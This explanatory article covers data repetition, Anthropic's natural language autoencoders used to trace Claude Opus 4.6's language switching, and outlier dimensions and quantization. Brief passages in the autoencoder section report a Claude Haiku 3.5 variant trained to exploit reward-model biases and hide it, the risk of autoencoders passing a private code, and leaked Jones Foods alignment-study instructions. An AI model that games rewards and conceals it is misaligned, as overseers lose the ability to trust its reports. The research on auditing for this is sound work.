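Developers also repeat text deliberately when they don't have enough of it. The main early study of this, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, covered about 400 training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Going through the data up to four times was almost as good as using new text. For example, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion unique tokens. They estimated the amount of new text that would be equally useful as:

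D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes through them, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are worth about as much as 3.7U tokens of new text, and 16 passes about as much as 10.5U. No amount of repetition can be worth more than about 16U.

This is consistent with the earlier findings. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole dataset equally, so no small part of it appeared hundreds of times. Under the Anthropic formula, the harmful range also starts at about 11 repeats for a model with 8.7 billion parameters, well above four.

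Later work replaced the single constant with a rule that depends on the model and the amount of data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that the extra loss from repetition is roughly proportional to:

z = (E − 1) × N / U

Here E is the number of passes through the data, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. If U stays fixed, a larger model has a higher z, and repetition harms it sooner. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If U grows in proportion to N, the best number hardly changes. This resolves much of the apparent disagreement between earlier studies about whether repetition harms larger models more.

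Chai and Xiong also found that a second pass over the same text is worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. Concentrating the same number of repeats on fewer passages raised the loss, consistent with the Anthropic result, and so did repeating each portion of the data several times in a row before moving to the next.

The best amount of repetition also depends on the kind of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) mixed repeated high-quality text from particular fields with web text that appeared only once, and found that the best number of repeats depended more on the field than on model size. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, when fine-tuning on long worked solutions, many passes through 200 examples can work better than a single pass through a larger set with the same number of training steps. The repeated examples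 also caused less forgetting, as measured by MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

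## Claude Opus 4.6 answering English prompts in other languages

Faulty fine-tuning data can also leave artifacts. During the training of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic, Chinese or Korean. A few customers who tried early versions also reported unexpected language switching. Anthropic's researchers investigated with a tool that turns activations into English text, and the results led them to a specific fault in the training data.

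In the main example, a person writes in English at 3 a.m. that they are drinking vodka while their mother sleeps in the next room. The person also says they feel like dying and wonders who would take care of her. An early version of the model answered in Russian, which the person might not be able to read.

### Turning an activation into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had already reported results from it under the name "activation oracle".

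An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a token's embedding would normally go. It writes a few short paragraphs, called an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from the explanation alone. If the prediction is accurate, the explanation must contain much of the activation's information.

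The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear formula converts its activation at the last token into the final estimate. The conversion is necessary because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the reconstructor's activation comes from reading a description rather than the original text.

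Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here z is the explanation the verbalizer writes for h, and AR(z) is the vector the reconstructor produces from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1. In earlier experiments with Google's Gemma 3 27B, a few vectors much longer than the rest had produced very large errors.

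They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The vector h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never received an activation in place of an embedding. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would need to track to predict what comes next. They trained both copies on these descriptions, paired with the activations at the end of each snippet, and reached an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for explanations that led to accurate reconstructions, and trained the reconstructor on the same explanations.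 The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require an explanation to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that looks like English. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

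### From a Russian reply to faulty training pairs

The researchers ran the tool on each token of the distressed user's message. At "next", the sixth word, the explanation included "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", it described a message in "broken English, likely translated from Russian". "Vodka" can't have influenced either explanation, because it comes later in the message and a language model's activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens.

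It could still have triggered the Russian reply. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

A second tool, a sparse autoencoder, also supported the explanations. It breaks an activation down into a small number of components, called features, which it has learned from many examples. One feature corresponded to Russia and raised the scores of words such as "Russia" and "Moscow". This feature was also active at "next".

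The researchers then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and searched the explanations for the names of languages. In all five, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model wrote anything in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the tool was not just naming languages at random.

The early and persistent references suggested that the model had learned to infer a user's "real" native language from English text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some fine-tuning examples had started out entirely in another language, and that only the prompts had been translated into English. If a Russian question were translated this way and its answer left in Russian, the model would have to infer the original language from the English question to predict the answer. Translations often contain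 unusual phrasing, so training would reward the model for detecting faint hints of the original language. It could then detect similar hints in messages originally written in English.

They later found training data that matched this description. The February system card includes the evidence from the activations but gives no cause for the switching. The May paper reports the faulty data.

### Missing tests

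The researchers had a specific hypothesis before they found the data, which makes the match more convincing than if they had browsed the training data for anything odd and then used it to explain the behaviour. But a large model's training data can contain many kinds of mistakes, and the paper doesn't give the number of faulty pairs or measure their influence. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that this data caused the switching. The paper treats the discovery as support for the hypothesis, which is the safer reading.

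The most direct test would be to correct or remove the faulty pairs, retrain the model and see whether the switching stops. Neither the paper nor the system card reports such a test or mentions a repair in its account of the case. The system card reports the behaviour in "earlier versions" of the model, which suggests it had at least become rare by release. Anthropic may have fixed the data, or later training may have suppressed the behaviour without a fix.

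The researchers also report no comparison with ordinary conversations, and they chose all five examples because the model had switched languages. If its activations often encode a guess about the user's native language even when it replies in English, something else must determine when it switches.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a way to test whether the Russian representation affected the reply, and they used it in a different case. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, and the explanation at the end of the first line suggested that the second would end in "rabbit". They edited the explanation to be about a mouse and gave both versions to the reconstructor. The difference between the two resulting vectors, Δ, gave them a direction in which to push the model's activation:

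h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time and some of the results were garbled. The paper doesn't report changing "Russian" to "English" in the same way, which could have shown whether the model's guess about the user led to the Russian reply.

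### How often the explanations are wrong

NLAs frequently invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model compare the claims in Opus 4.6's explanations with the original texts. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes their finding that 64% of claims about general themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details.

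Claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from an explanation harms the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this difference is too noisy to check individual claims reliably. All these tests concern claims about the text, which can be checked by reading it. Claims about what the model is inferring are harder to check, and their error rate is unknown.

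*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also shows that a good reconstruction score does not guarantee true explanations. In the summer of 2026, researchers in the MATS training programme trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from normal descriptions of the text, and the other started from false descriptions that they told Claude to write.

| | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
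|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accurate claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although more than 99% of the second one's claims were false. Reinforcement learning made the normal NLA less accurate. One likely reason is that a few correct words carry most of the useful information. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67.

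Reinforcement learning did remove content that was simply irrelevant. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, the sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps.

These results come from a small model and a small dataset, and the Opus 4.6 tool is considerably more accurate. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also says the explanations are sometimes incomplete or inaccurate, and proposes additional training based on preferences between outputs to improve them.

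The language-switching diagnosis relies on a general theme that recurs at many tokens, which is the more dependable kind of claim. But the verbalizer may have had the same bias as the model, because Anthropic built it from an early version of Opus 4.6 that may already have been trained on the faulty pairs. It could then have described a Russian speaker based on hints in the activation that the original model did not interpret that way. The Russia feature is the best evidence against this, because a sparse autoencoder is a much simpler tool with less capacity to add inferences that the original model did not make. However, the system card reports such a feature only for the Russian example.

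A controlled test gives some idea of how often NLAs lead to the right cause. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the known biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training, and to hide this. The training produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. AI agents then had to find the motive behind these habits without seeing the training data. In its summary, Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

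Compute also limits the method. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so running one on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Researchers therefore have to notice a strange reply first and then choose which tokens to examine.

### A wrong answer that the model kept repeating

The paper's appendix describes a second odd behaviour in Opus 4.6, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one geometry problem, the model reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives an area S of 24. It worked out 24 several times but kept writing 48, with remarks such as "I keep writing 48 by accident", and gave 48 as its final answer.

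Anthropic already suspected that the model had memorized answers from problems with incorrect labels, and used the NLA to investigate. In this case, Anthropic could check the problem's label, which was wrong. Training had given the model a higher reward for answering 48 than 24.

Two tools supported the link between the label and the behaviour. An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output, traced the final "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. The NLA's explanation at a token in the problem included "the standard answer is 48". The model therefore probably recognized the problem and retrieved the memorized answer before calculating anything.

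The evidence for this example is stronger than for the language switching, because Anthropic could identify the specific training error. However, that error doesn't explain every case of answer thrashing. In the April 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the same behaviour with other text, such as the names of variables in code. It now thinks that memorized sequences can cause the problem even if they don't come from wrong labels.

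Answer thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's. Anthropic does not attribute the decline to corrected labels. The model usually recovered, but sometimes gave up and returned something like an empty list.

### Other training faults found in 2026

The interpretability company Goodfire ran the kind of retraining test that the language-switching case lacks. Its *Probe based data attribution* concerns a harmful behaviour that arose unintentionally in OLMo 2, a family of open models, during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers compared several methods of ranking the training pairs by their likely contribution to the behaviour. They then either removed the top 30,000 pairs or swapped the preferred and rejected answers in them, and repeated this stage of training from the same starting point.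 A control run used the unchanged data. OLMo's developers had published intermediate versions of the model, so outsiders could see at which stage the behaviour appeared and repeat only that stage.

Anthropic also found broken training tasks for Opus 4.6 by monitoring features related to being tested. One group of these features was active for a genuine reason in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. Some of these transcripts involved tasks that the model could not complete as written, such as one that required a database nobody had set up and another that required a proof of a statement the model had found to be false. The model usually wrote about its suspicions too, so a search of its written reasoning could have found many of the same tasks.

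For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tracked activation patterns associated with emotion words. In one transcript, a tool the model needed returned no output in 847 attempts. The pattern for "frustrated" peaked early, while the pattern for "desperate" built more gradually. Anthropic says signs of negative emotion sometimes helped the company find and fix badly framed training tasks, though such signs can also appear in a model's writing.

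In a 2024 study, researchers gave Claude fictional instructions to play down animal welfare for the benefit of a company called Jones Foods. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to these instructions when they were not in its prompt. Anthropic had seen the same behavior in Claude 4 models, and believes the models learned it from transcripts published with the study, which were probably never meant to influence them.

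The final version of Opus 4.6 did this much less often, although Anthropic made no targeted fix. But when the researchers applied the NLA to one of its normal answers, the explanations still mentioned Jones Foods and December 2024, when the study appeared. A model can therefore retain traces of its training data after the visible behaviour has mostly disappeared. The same could be true of the language switching, so even if the Russian replies stopped, the model might still be inferring its users' native languages.

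## Outlier dimensions, token frequency and the Adam optimizer

Outlier dimensions are the handful of residual-stream coordinates that have unusually large values at most tokens. They can ruin quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Researchers retrained models with different optimizers and traced the outliers largely to Adam, the standard optimizer, although normalization also contributes.

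### Two dimensions out of 768

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Its base version has 110 million parameters and 768 dimensions. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that the model depends heavily on two of those dimensions, 308 and 381.

The researchers found the two outlier dimensions by looking at the layer normalization at the end of each layer, which gives every dimension its own learned scale and offset. In at least half of the layers, the scale and offset of these two dimensions were both more than three standard deviations from the average. The researchers then set them to zero in all 12 layers, which changed 48 weights in total. BERT's loss on hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, compared with 2.31 when they did the same to two random dimensions. In RoBERTa, a later version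 of BERT, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85, and the model also replaced words that weren't hidden.

Disabling the outlier dimensions in a version of BERT already fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another lowered its score on MNLI, the standard test of that skill, from 84.1% to 56.2%. Disabling them before fine-tuning lowered the score by only 1.4 points, so the model could learn to do without them. Their positions also seem arbitrary, since two published BERT models with the same design had outliers in different dimensions.

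### How one large value ruins the others

Developers usually store each number in a model with 16 bits. Using 8 bits halves the memory, but allows only 256 different values. The most common method scales all the numbers by the largest one and rounds to a whole number q:

q = round(127 × x / largest |x|)

If the largest value is 3, the steps between neighbouring values are about 0.024, and 0.2 becomes 0.19. If the largest value is 60, the steps are about 0.47, and 0.2 becomes 0, as does every other value with a magnitude below about 0.24. With 4 bits, where q runs only from −7 to 7, the same largest value would give steps of about 8.6, and every value with a magnitude below about 4.3 would become 0.

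In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found this in large language models. They counted a value as an outlier if its size was at least 6 and the same dimension had values that large in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of token positions. A model with 6.7 billion parameters produced about 150,000 outliers while reading 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions. Giving each token its own quantization scale hardly helps, because most tokens have a large value in the same dimensions.

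The damage shows up in perplexity:

| Parameters | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Plain 8-bit rounding | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

Plain rounding made the largest model perform worse than a model a tenth of its size. It also badly degraded the smallest model, which had only one outlier dimension by this definition, so the number of outlier dimensions doesn't explain all of the damage.

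Deleting the outliers is not an option. When Dettmers and colleagues set these dimensions to zero, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% for the same number of random dimensions. Their method, LLM.int8(), therefore keeps them at full precision and splits each matrix multiplication in two:

XW ≈ X₁W₁ (in 16 bits) + X₂W₂ (in 8 bits, then scaled back)

X₁ contains the dimensions with any value above 6, and X₂ contains the rest, which is more than 99.9% of the values. The method preserved the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity and reduced the memory needed for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, by a factor of 1.96. A server with eight consumer graphics cards could then run a model of that size. The researchers added the method to Hugging Face Transformers, a software library. It can slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, though these usually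 fit in memory without it.

The share of layers affected by outliers rises smoothly as perplexity falls, which suggests that outliers grow as a model gets better at predicting text. The same data show a sudden increase when plotted against model size, from 65% of layers at 6 billion parameters to 100% at 6.7 billion. If outliers do grow with prediction quality, smaller models should have them too, and later experiments found them in a model with 12 million parameters.

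### Do common words cause the outliers?

A few tokens make up much of ordinary text, while most tokens are rare. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, proposed that this imbalance causes the outliers. They ran BERT on Wikipedia text and found that the values in its two outlier dimensions correlated with how often each token occurred in the training data, much more strongly than the values in random dimensions did. When they disabled the outliers, BERT predicted common tokens too often and rare ones too seldom.

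To test whether frequency was the cause, they trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights. The first read text with a separator token after every sentence. The second had one only after every 256 tokens, which cut the number of separators about tenfold. For the third, the researchers kept the separators between sentences but replaced many common words with random rare ones. They then measured accuracy on MNLI:

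| Training text | Full model | Without its most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after each sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Many common words replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Making word frequencies more even almost removed the model's dependence on its outliers. However, Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this model was worse to begin with, which might explain part of the difference. The second model's result is also hard to explain by frequency alone, because using the separator less often made the outlier more important. The researchers suggest that this model had only one damaging outlier and relied on it more.

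The researchers found no outliers in two transformers for proteins and audio, which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens, but they did find them in a transformer that classifies images. Disabling two of that model's dimensions lowered its accuracy on a 100-category test from 92.5% to 84.9%. An image model has no vocabulary of words, so outliers can form without uneven word frequencies.

Frequency might still explain why a language model stores something large that most tokens have in common, but not why the model stores it in one or two dimensions instead of spreading it over all of them.

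### Why any dimension should be special

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) at Anthropic studied this second question in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Each block reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If the stream were rotated, so that every new dimension was a mixture of all the old ones, and the matrices were adjusted to match, the model would still compute the same thing. These operations therefore favour no dimension over another.

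If feature directions were random, a feature would contribute about 1/√d of its length to each of d dimensions. In a residual stream with 1,280 dimensions, a feature of length 100 would typically add about 3 to each. A very large value in a single dimension means that something makes individual dimensions special. Researchers call this a privileged basis.

Elhage and colleagues measured this effect by kurtosis, which shows how extreme the largest values in a vector are:

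K = average of (x − μ)⁴ / (average of (x − μ)²)²

Here x runs over the values in one token's vector and μ is their average. A vector pointing in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3, the same as a bell curve. If one value is far larger in magnitude than all the others, the kurtosis is close to the number of dimensions. Some papers subtract 3 and report the result as excess kurtosis.

The researchers trained a model with 200 million parameters, in which a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions, and tested possible causes one at a time. Layer normalization was an obvious candidate because it subtracts the average across dimensions and gives each dimension its own scale. When they trained a model with a version that did neither, the outliers remained and were, if anything, slightly more extreme.

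Another possible cause was numerical precision. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so a small number can lose accuracy when it is added to a large one. Keeping large values in their own dimensions might avoid this. The researchers rotated a trained model and its loss hardly changed, so the model didn't need its original dimensions to work accurately.

The model might still have needed the outliers during training. The researchers therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation for all the blocks, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. But when all the blocks shared a rotation, the outliers reappeared in the rotated vectors that the blocks worked with.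 Only faint traces of them were left when the rotations were separate.

This suggests that the outliers form in the coordinates of the weights and depend on many layers sharing those coordinates. Adam works in those coordinates because it adjusts each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues therefore tentatively identified Adam as the cause. They had ruled out other explanations but had not trained a model with a different optimizer.

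### Adam depends on the choice of axes

If m and v are Adam's running averages of a weight's gradient and of its square, η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, Adam changes the weight by:

−η × m / (√v + ε)

On Adam's first step, after bias correction, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute value, so every weight whose gradient isn't close to zero moves by about the same distance.

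Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4). Ignoring η and the minus sign, Adam's first step is (3/3, 4/4), or (1, 1). Rotating the axes can turn the same gradient into (5, 0). Adam's step is then (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes instead of (1, 1). Plain gradient descent would give (3, 4) in the original axes both times.

The example proves that Adam treats the axes as special, but not that this leads to outliers. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested that in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which scales all weights' gradients equally. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD.

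Caples and Neuhaus chose such a small model because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss. The comparison is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, because the architecture, text and final loss were the same. It also suggests that token frequency alone doesn't produce them, since the SGD model was trained on the same common and rare words without developing outliers. Caples and Neuhaus did not work out how Adam makes a model's features line up with particular dimensions.

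### Adam is not the whole cause

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, repeated the comparison with a model of 130 million parameters based on GPT-2. They also tested RMSProp, which scales each weight's gradient as Adam does but doesn't average the gradients themselves, and an optimizer of their own called OrthoAdam. Before Adam's calculations, OrthoAdam multiplies the gradient g by a fixed random rotation Q, and it rotates the resulting step back afterwards:

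step = Qᵀ × Adam(Q × g)

Adam still adjusts each coordinate separately, but each one is now a random mixture of many weights.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum (8 times longer) | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum (8 times longer) | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

All five models had two other unusual features: a normalization with one scale for all dimensions, and a modified softmax that lets attention heads attend to nothing. Both were essential for keeping kurtosis low. Kurtosis was 323 with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, and 381 with the modified softmax and ordinary RMSNorm, which has a separate scale for each dimension.

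The effect of softmax is easier to understand from longer training runs, in which Kaul and colleagues measured the first token separately:

| Softmax | Optimizer | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Modified | Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| Modified | OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 |

Changing the optimizer removed most of the outliers at ordinary tokens, but removing those at the first token also required the change to softmax. The extreme values at the first token are probably massive activations, which, unlike outlier dimensions, affect only a few tokens.

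*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained with Adam developed outliers with every kind of normalization tested, even one with no learned scales. The outliers almost disappeared when the researchers removed the usual normalization layers. Removing those layers normally makes training unstable, so their "Outlier Protected" block also shrinks what it adds to the residual stream and keeps attention from collapsing onto a single token. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis stayed below 10 with this block, compared with more than 600 for the standard design, at about the same loss.

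The researchers also reduced the outliers while keeping the normalization, just by switching to SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam on axes chosen from the gradients. They concluded that the extreme outliers in large models come from combining normalization before each block with an optimizer that scales every weight separately. A lower learning rate or a larger ε in Adam reduced the outliers too, but at 7 billion parameters the larger ε made the model learn much more slowly.

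Their analysis also suggests how word frequency could fit in. If n tokens have vectors with d dimensions, scaled so that the average squared value is 1, then:

n² × d × kurtosis + C = S

S is the sum of the squared dot products between all pairs of token vectors, and C measures how strongly different dimensions vary together. This version of kurtosis averages each dimension over all tokens first, so its values are not comparable with those above. When a layer's token vectors are similar, S is large, so either kurtosis or C must also be large. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the most similar tokens also had the highest kurtosis, and similarity and kurtosis rose and fell together during training.

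Uneven word frequencies might help make the vectors similar, and Adam might then concentrate what they share in a few dimensions. Repeating the three BERT training runs with SGD would be a good test of this idea.

### Training models that are easy to quantize

Without outliers, models in these experiments usually lost much less accuracy when the researchers quantized them. He and colleagues trained models with 125 million parameters and stored both their weights and their activations in 8 bits. These four used the same learning rate:

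| Block | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Original perplexity | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adam | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected | Adam | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Changing either the block or the optimizer prevented most of the damage. Kaul and colleagues reported an even larger effect when they stored only the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter model in 4 bits. Perplexity rose from 13.4 to about 3,578 with Adam and ordinary softmax, but only from 13.3 to 13.6 with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax. The researchers changed the optimizer and softmax together, so this test doesn't show how much OrthoAdam contributed. Activation outliers can affect quantization even when only the weights are quantized, because the largest weights tend to act on outlier dimensions.

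*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* uses Muon, an optimizer from 2024 that works on whole weight matrices. Any matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ says how strongly G stretches each one. Muon averages the gradients over time and then makes all the stretches equal:

UΣVᵀ → UVᵀ

If a rotation R turns the gradient G into RG, Muon's step changes from UVᵀ to RUVᵀ, which is the original step rotated by R. Muon therefore doesn't favour any particular axes.

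In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Muon was not enough by itself to prevent outliers. One reason is that developers normally use Adam for the embeddings, because Muon is slow there and doesn't learn as well. Another is that RMSNorm has a learned scale for each dimension. The researchers replaced these scales with a single one for all dimensions and added a learned matrix next to each embedding table to spread outliers across dimensions. After training, developers can merge these matrices into the tables, so the finished model has the usual structure.

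They compared models with 1.4 billion parameters after 100 billion tokens of training, then stored the weights, activations and saved attention keys and values in 4 bits:

| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Original perplexity | 4-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | About 80,000 |
| Muon alone | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | About 10,000 |
| Full method | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

A version that also used Muon for the embeddings still had an excess kurtosis of 361, which is further evidence that Adam is not the only cause of outliers. However, Muon made the remaining outliers easier to handle. When the researchers also rotated the activations inside the feed-forward blocks, the 4-bit perplexity of the model trained with Muon alone fell to 15.8, while the Adam model's stayed at about 30,000.

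Park and colleagues then trained a model with the full method on a trillion tokens, and it remained free of outliers. When quantized to 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Training took 2% longer but used a third less memory.

Developers can also discourage outliers directly. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) found that outliers appear early in training. Its method penalizes high kurtosis in the layers' outputs and trains the model with rounded inputs so that it learns to work with them. A billion-parameter model trained this way on 20 billion tokens was competitive in 4 bits with an ordinary 16-bit model.

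### Fewer outliers don't guarantee better quantization

Kurtosis is an imperfect predictor of how much quantization will degrade a model. In one comparison by He and colleagues, a larger ε in Adam lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6, but the 8-bit perplexity rose from 59 to 216.

A larger study found no useful relationship between the size of a model's outliers and its accuracy after quantization. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with different optimizers until they reached the same loss, then quantized their weights and activations to 4 bits. Muon produced the smallest outliers, measured as the ratio of the largest value to the median, and Shampoo produced the largest. But at 1.5 billion parameters, the Muon model averaged only 47.75% accuracy after quantization, compared with 62.51% for AdamW, the usual variant of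 Adam, and 63.88% for Shampoo.

They explain this by how rounding errors build up from layer to layer. If h is a layer's original output and h′ its output in the quantized model, the relative error splits into three parts:

‖h′ − h‖² / ‖h‖² = A + B + C

A layer's error comes from errors in earlier layers, rounding in the current layer, and the interaction between the two. A measure of outliers partly indicates the rounding error but reveals little about the error carried over from earlier layers. A model can also amplify small errors until they do more harm than a few large ones.

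Vlassis and colleagues' study does not show that outliers are harmless, because it compared accuracy with outliers measured at the output of the last block, and He and colleagues found that the most extreme outliers rarely occur in the final layers. But the Muon models' poor accuracy doesn't depend on where the outliers were measured, and it fits Park and colleagues' finding that Muon alone left their model unusable in 4 bits.

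Fine-tuning with Muon instead of Adam seems to make only a small difference. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found that models fine-tuned with Muon had lower kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same on the other two. The Muon models lost less accuracy when quantized to 4 bits on six of the eight.

Muon has nevertheless been used to train very large models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter Chinese model from 2025, was pretrained with a variant called MuonClip. Outliers were probably not the main reason, because Muon also improves accuracy. In Vlassis and colleagues' tests before quantization, it gave the best accuracy at every size from 350 million parameters up. Switching to Muon after pretraining is harder, because models pretrained with Adam don't necessarily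 fine-tune well with it.

Developers can still remove outliers from a finished model by rotating its residual stream, as *QuaRot* (2024) does. Elhage and colleagues had used the same freedom to rotate the stream to test numerical precision. The rotation spreads each outlier over many dimensions, and adjusting the model's matrices to match keeps the output the same. With weights, activations and saved attention data all in 4 bits, the model kept 99% of its accuracy on tasks it had not been trained for. But according to *OffQ* (2026), activations still vary too widely after such rotations for 4-bit quantization to work reliably.

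## Massive activations in a few tokens and dimensions

Massive activations are single enormous values in the residual stream that, unlike outlier dimensions, appear at only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) and found that setting four of them to zero makes Llama 2 7B useless. Later work traced them to an early feed-forward block and found designs that largely avoid them without making the model worse at predicting text.

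### A handful of huge values

Sun, Chen and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer's output. When Llama 2 7B reads a short sentence, a layer outputs about 40,000 values, and at most four of them qualify.

| Model | Two largest values | Median | Dimensions | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token, first period or line break |
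| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token, punctuation, words like "and" and "of" |

In Llama 2 7B, the huge values appear suddenly in the second layer's output and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32. In Llama 2 70B, they can exceed 15,000.

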